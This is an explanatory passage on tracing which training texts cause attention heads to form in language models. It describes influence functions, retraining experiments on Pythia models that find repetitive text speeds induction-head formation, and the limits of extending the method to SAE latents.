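Even an accurate estimate of when a feature formed doesn't explain why it formed. A crosscoder, like an SAE, learns only from activations, so it doesn't record the text or gradient steps that produced them.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, look for the responsible text using influence functions, which estimate how a quantity would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For an attention head with weights $\theta_h$, a score $f$ for how well the head does its job, and a training example $s$ with loss $L(s)$, the influence is

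$$-\nabla_{\theta_h} L(s)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. The exact matrix would be far too large, so the team approximates it. For example, if $H$ is the identity, $\nabla L(s) = (-1, 0)$, and $\nabla f = (2, 0)$, then the influence is 2, so training on $s$ moves the head's weights in a direction that improves the head's score.

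Researchers computed how much each training example influenced the formation of induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, covering the period when these heads form. They then retrained the models with up to 10% of the examples changed. Removing the most influential examples delayed or hindered the heads' formation, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and long runs of the same characters. This fits what induction heads do, which is continue repeated sequences.

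The retrained models ended with similar head scores, and induction heads still began to form when Chen and colleagues discarded 95% of the examples at random. Particular texts therefore affect how quickly a head forms more than whether it forms. They computed influences for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models, so they did not test this at those sizes.

These experiments concern attention heads, whose function researchers can score directly. For SAE latents, Chen and colleagues give only preliminary examples. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) derives a related influence formula for a regression on 75 selected SAE latents. To show that particular texts caused a latent to form, researchers would have to remove those texts, retrain the model and find the same latent in the new model. Finding it is harder because dictionaries differ between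 training runs.
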